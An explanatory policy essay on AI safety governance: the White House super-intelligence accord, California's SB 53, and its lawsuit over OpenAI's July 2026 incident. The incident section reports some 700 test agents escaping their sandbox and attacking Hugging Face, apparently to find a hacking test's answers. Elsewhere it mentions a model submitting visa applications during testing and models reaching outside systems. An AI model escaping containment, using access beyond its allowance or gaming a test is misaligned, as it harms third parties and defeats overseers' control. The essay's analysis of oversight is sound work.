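The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is two pages long, one of them taken up by signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

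1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

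As written, the Accord is better designed for accountability than the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. It gives auditors somebody to report to, while the earlier commitments set up no internal body to hold a company to account. But the Accord contains no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

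The Accord also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
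| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement, because on January 1 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could meet every deadline without an audit taking place, since, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order is also awkward. Companies are supposed to hire an auditor a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, with almost no evidence about whether anyone follows them.

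The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by running a few tests on a finished model, without checking whether the company's own monitoring was switched on. The change in wording may just be loose drafting, but the companies will choose which wording to put in the contract.

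Supporters think cooperation will work better than regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Supporters' best argument is speed. Just over two months after signing, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, while Congress has failed to pass binding safeguards. The Accord also covers Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, on the same terms as companies that already had detailed safety frameworks.

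The main objection to the Accord is that the companies have signed something like it before. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding", and the White House commitments of 2023 were nonbinding too. Eighteen months after those commitments were made, outsiders could confirm only about half of them. Jackson's complaint that it is naive to leave release decisions to private companies also applies, since the Accord leaves all of those decisions to them. Anthropic, one of the signatories, seems to want more. Two months after signing, its chief executive urged the government to require pauses in training.

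The government may have more influence than the lack of a penalty suggests. In October the task force told AI developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic model prompted this instruction by submitting visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill would hesitate to ignore such an instruction. But this pressure depends on who is in office and what they care about at the time, so companies can't predict it and the public can't rely on it.

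The Accord could also gain legal force by accident. If a company copies its four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine the company for not following them. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering this.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what happens when a developer's safeguards fail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment. About 700 of them attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the hacking test. They accessed five customer datasets,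 but Hugging Face found no other effects on its customers' models or applications. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

#### Did OpenAI break its policy?

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken its own policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High hacking ability needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI had not found the models in the July tests to be Critical. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents during a test without clearly breaking the rule that governs its most dangerous models.

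OpenAI makes a more relevant promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that counts under SB 53. It writes that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outward connections. In July the models did run in an isolated environment, but the isolation failed. OpenAI could argue that it provided the sandbox it promised, while California could argue that an environment the agents could escape barely counts as a sandbox. Both readings are possible because the promise sets no standard for how well the isolation must work. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed to the public but only "in some cases" those it uses internally, so a model still in testing may not be covered at all.

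#### Why SB 53 did not apply

OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the attack, which fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

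The late amendments that cut the fine also narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every odd thing a model does in testing. But in those categories, the state learns of a failure only after someone is hurt, even though regulators in aviation and nuclear power learn a good deal from near misses.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed before it passed, to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. The request is partly self-interested, since a new law would impose on rivals the costs that OpenAI had already begun to pay. OpenAI's proposed definition is also narrow. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so it would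 have covered the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the agents that crashed OpenAI's own server on July 4.

#### Who investigated, and what changed?

OpenAI investigated itself and published a technical report on August 26. METR investigated independently with OpenAI's cooperation, and Hugging Face did its own investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena on September 30. Of these investigators, only Bonta could compel OpenAI to hand over documents.

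OpenAI built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, paused some training and added monitoring that can page staff within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, as well as most other uses (*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, EconoTimes, 2026). A company that only wanted better headlines would probably not accept that much overhead. Most of these changes came before anyone had sued, so the embarrassment and the danger itself seem to have been enough to prompt them.

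#### Who answered for it?

There is no public sign that any executive lost a job, a bonus or a responsibility because of the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the test environment or who decided to resume hacking tests on July 7, three days after the server crashed. The Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation, but it does not appear to have published any findings of its own.

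OpenAI had a decent reason not to fire anyone quickly, because it needed its engineers to explain what had gone wrong. But that reason applies only to the people who ran the test, not to the executives who decided how much to spend on containing it. The board committee could say which executive was accountable and what it concluded about their decisions.

#### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. He did not name any individual as a defendant. (Florida's attorney general did name Sam Altman, in a June lawsuit about harm to consumers.)

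The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not appear to seek penalties under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the complaint as alleging that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while flouting its own policies. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth before safety, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

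A voluntary policy can also gain legal force through consumer protection law. A company that tells customers it follows strict safety rules has made a claim about its product. If that claim is false, these laws, which long predate modern AI, can apply whether or not the policy counts as a framework under SB 53. Companies that never mention safety would be much harder to sue this way.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. How bad this is depends on the undisclosed incidents, which might include serious escapes or might be agents that briefly opened a file they shouldn't have. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

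OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In a statement to the Associated Press, it pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems, and Meta has disclosed one. But this does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards, which would be wrong even if every competitor did the same.

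The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, the total for both defendants would be

700 × $2,500 × 2 = $3.5 million.

If a judge instead counted a million Californians who had read misleading statements, the total would be $5 billion. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the possible penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts. The court orders California is seeking could matter more. They would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it improperly obtained and surrender any profits from them. A trial could also force the company to produce records that no reviewer has seen.

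None of this has been proved, and the case may take years. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". He could also try to enforce the binding agreement he signed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. That agreement includes commitments on security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), but the reported claims do not rest on it.

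### Does the threat of a fine make frameworks vaguer?

Suppose a company plans to give outside testers 14 days with each model, but expects to fall short on one release in ten. If its framework says "14 days", it will break the law each time it falls short. If the framework says "sufficient time", it may never break the law. Even a small fine is a reason to delete the number, since doing so is easy and a lawyer reviewing the draft has no legal reason to keep it. Larger fines would make companies more careful to keep their promises, but would also discourage them from making any.

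SB 53 limits this somewhat. A framework has to cover all ten topics, and publishing one that doesn't comply is itself a violation. But the law mostly requires a company to describe its approach, so a statement as vague as "we consult experts where appropriate" can meet the requirement.

#### Two documents instead of one

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

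OpenAI's strictest promise is in the document that California would find harder to enforce, the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches Critical hacking ability, that framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same ability, which it calls Tier 3, in nearly the same words but does not explicitly require a halt. In that document, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable.

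Other wording in the legal document is also soft. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. However, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote five months before SB 53 became law, also has plenty of soft wording, including on outside experts.

In some respects, however, the law seems to have produced more promises, or firmer ones. The legal framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. It omits the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor is careless. It also commits OpenAI to considering every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and to fixing any breach of the EU code.

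It is also uncertain whether the separation will work. OpenAI writes in the legal framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. The Midas Project's complaint, which came three months before OpenAI published the separate document, treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, as Fortune (2026) reported it. A court might still decide that a company can't publicly call a policy the foundation of its approach and then deny that it has to follow it, and the distinction may not matter under consumer protection law.

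#### Is the law to blame?

The timing doesn't make clear whether SB 53 led companies to weaken their policies. Google DeepMind and xAI both made their frameworks vaguer in August and September 2025, while legislators were debating the bill. Anthropic dropped its implied pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but did not cite the law as a reason. Having a separate document for legal compliance did make Anthropic's change easier, because SB 53's duty to justify revisions probably did not extend to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

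Nobody seems to have systematically compared the wording of frameworks before and after the law. Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores would make a good baseline. A researcher could grade the current editions on the same 65 criteria, scoring legal and voluntary documents separately, and see whether companies outside California's reach changed less. For now, there is fairly strong evidence that companies are separating their legal and voluntary documents, but weak evidence that fines have made companies vaguer overall.

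Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to write vague policies by amending SB 53 to require each company to state which role approves a release, how long outside testers get and how soon the board hears of a breach. Each company would still set its own terms. Lawmakers could also lower the penalty for a breach that a company finds, reports and fixes itself. A developer that promised testers 14 days but sometimes gave them only 12 would then risk less by putting a specific number in its policy.
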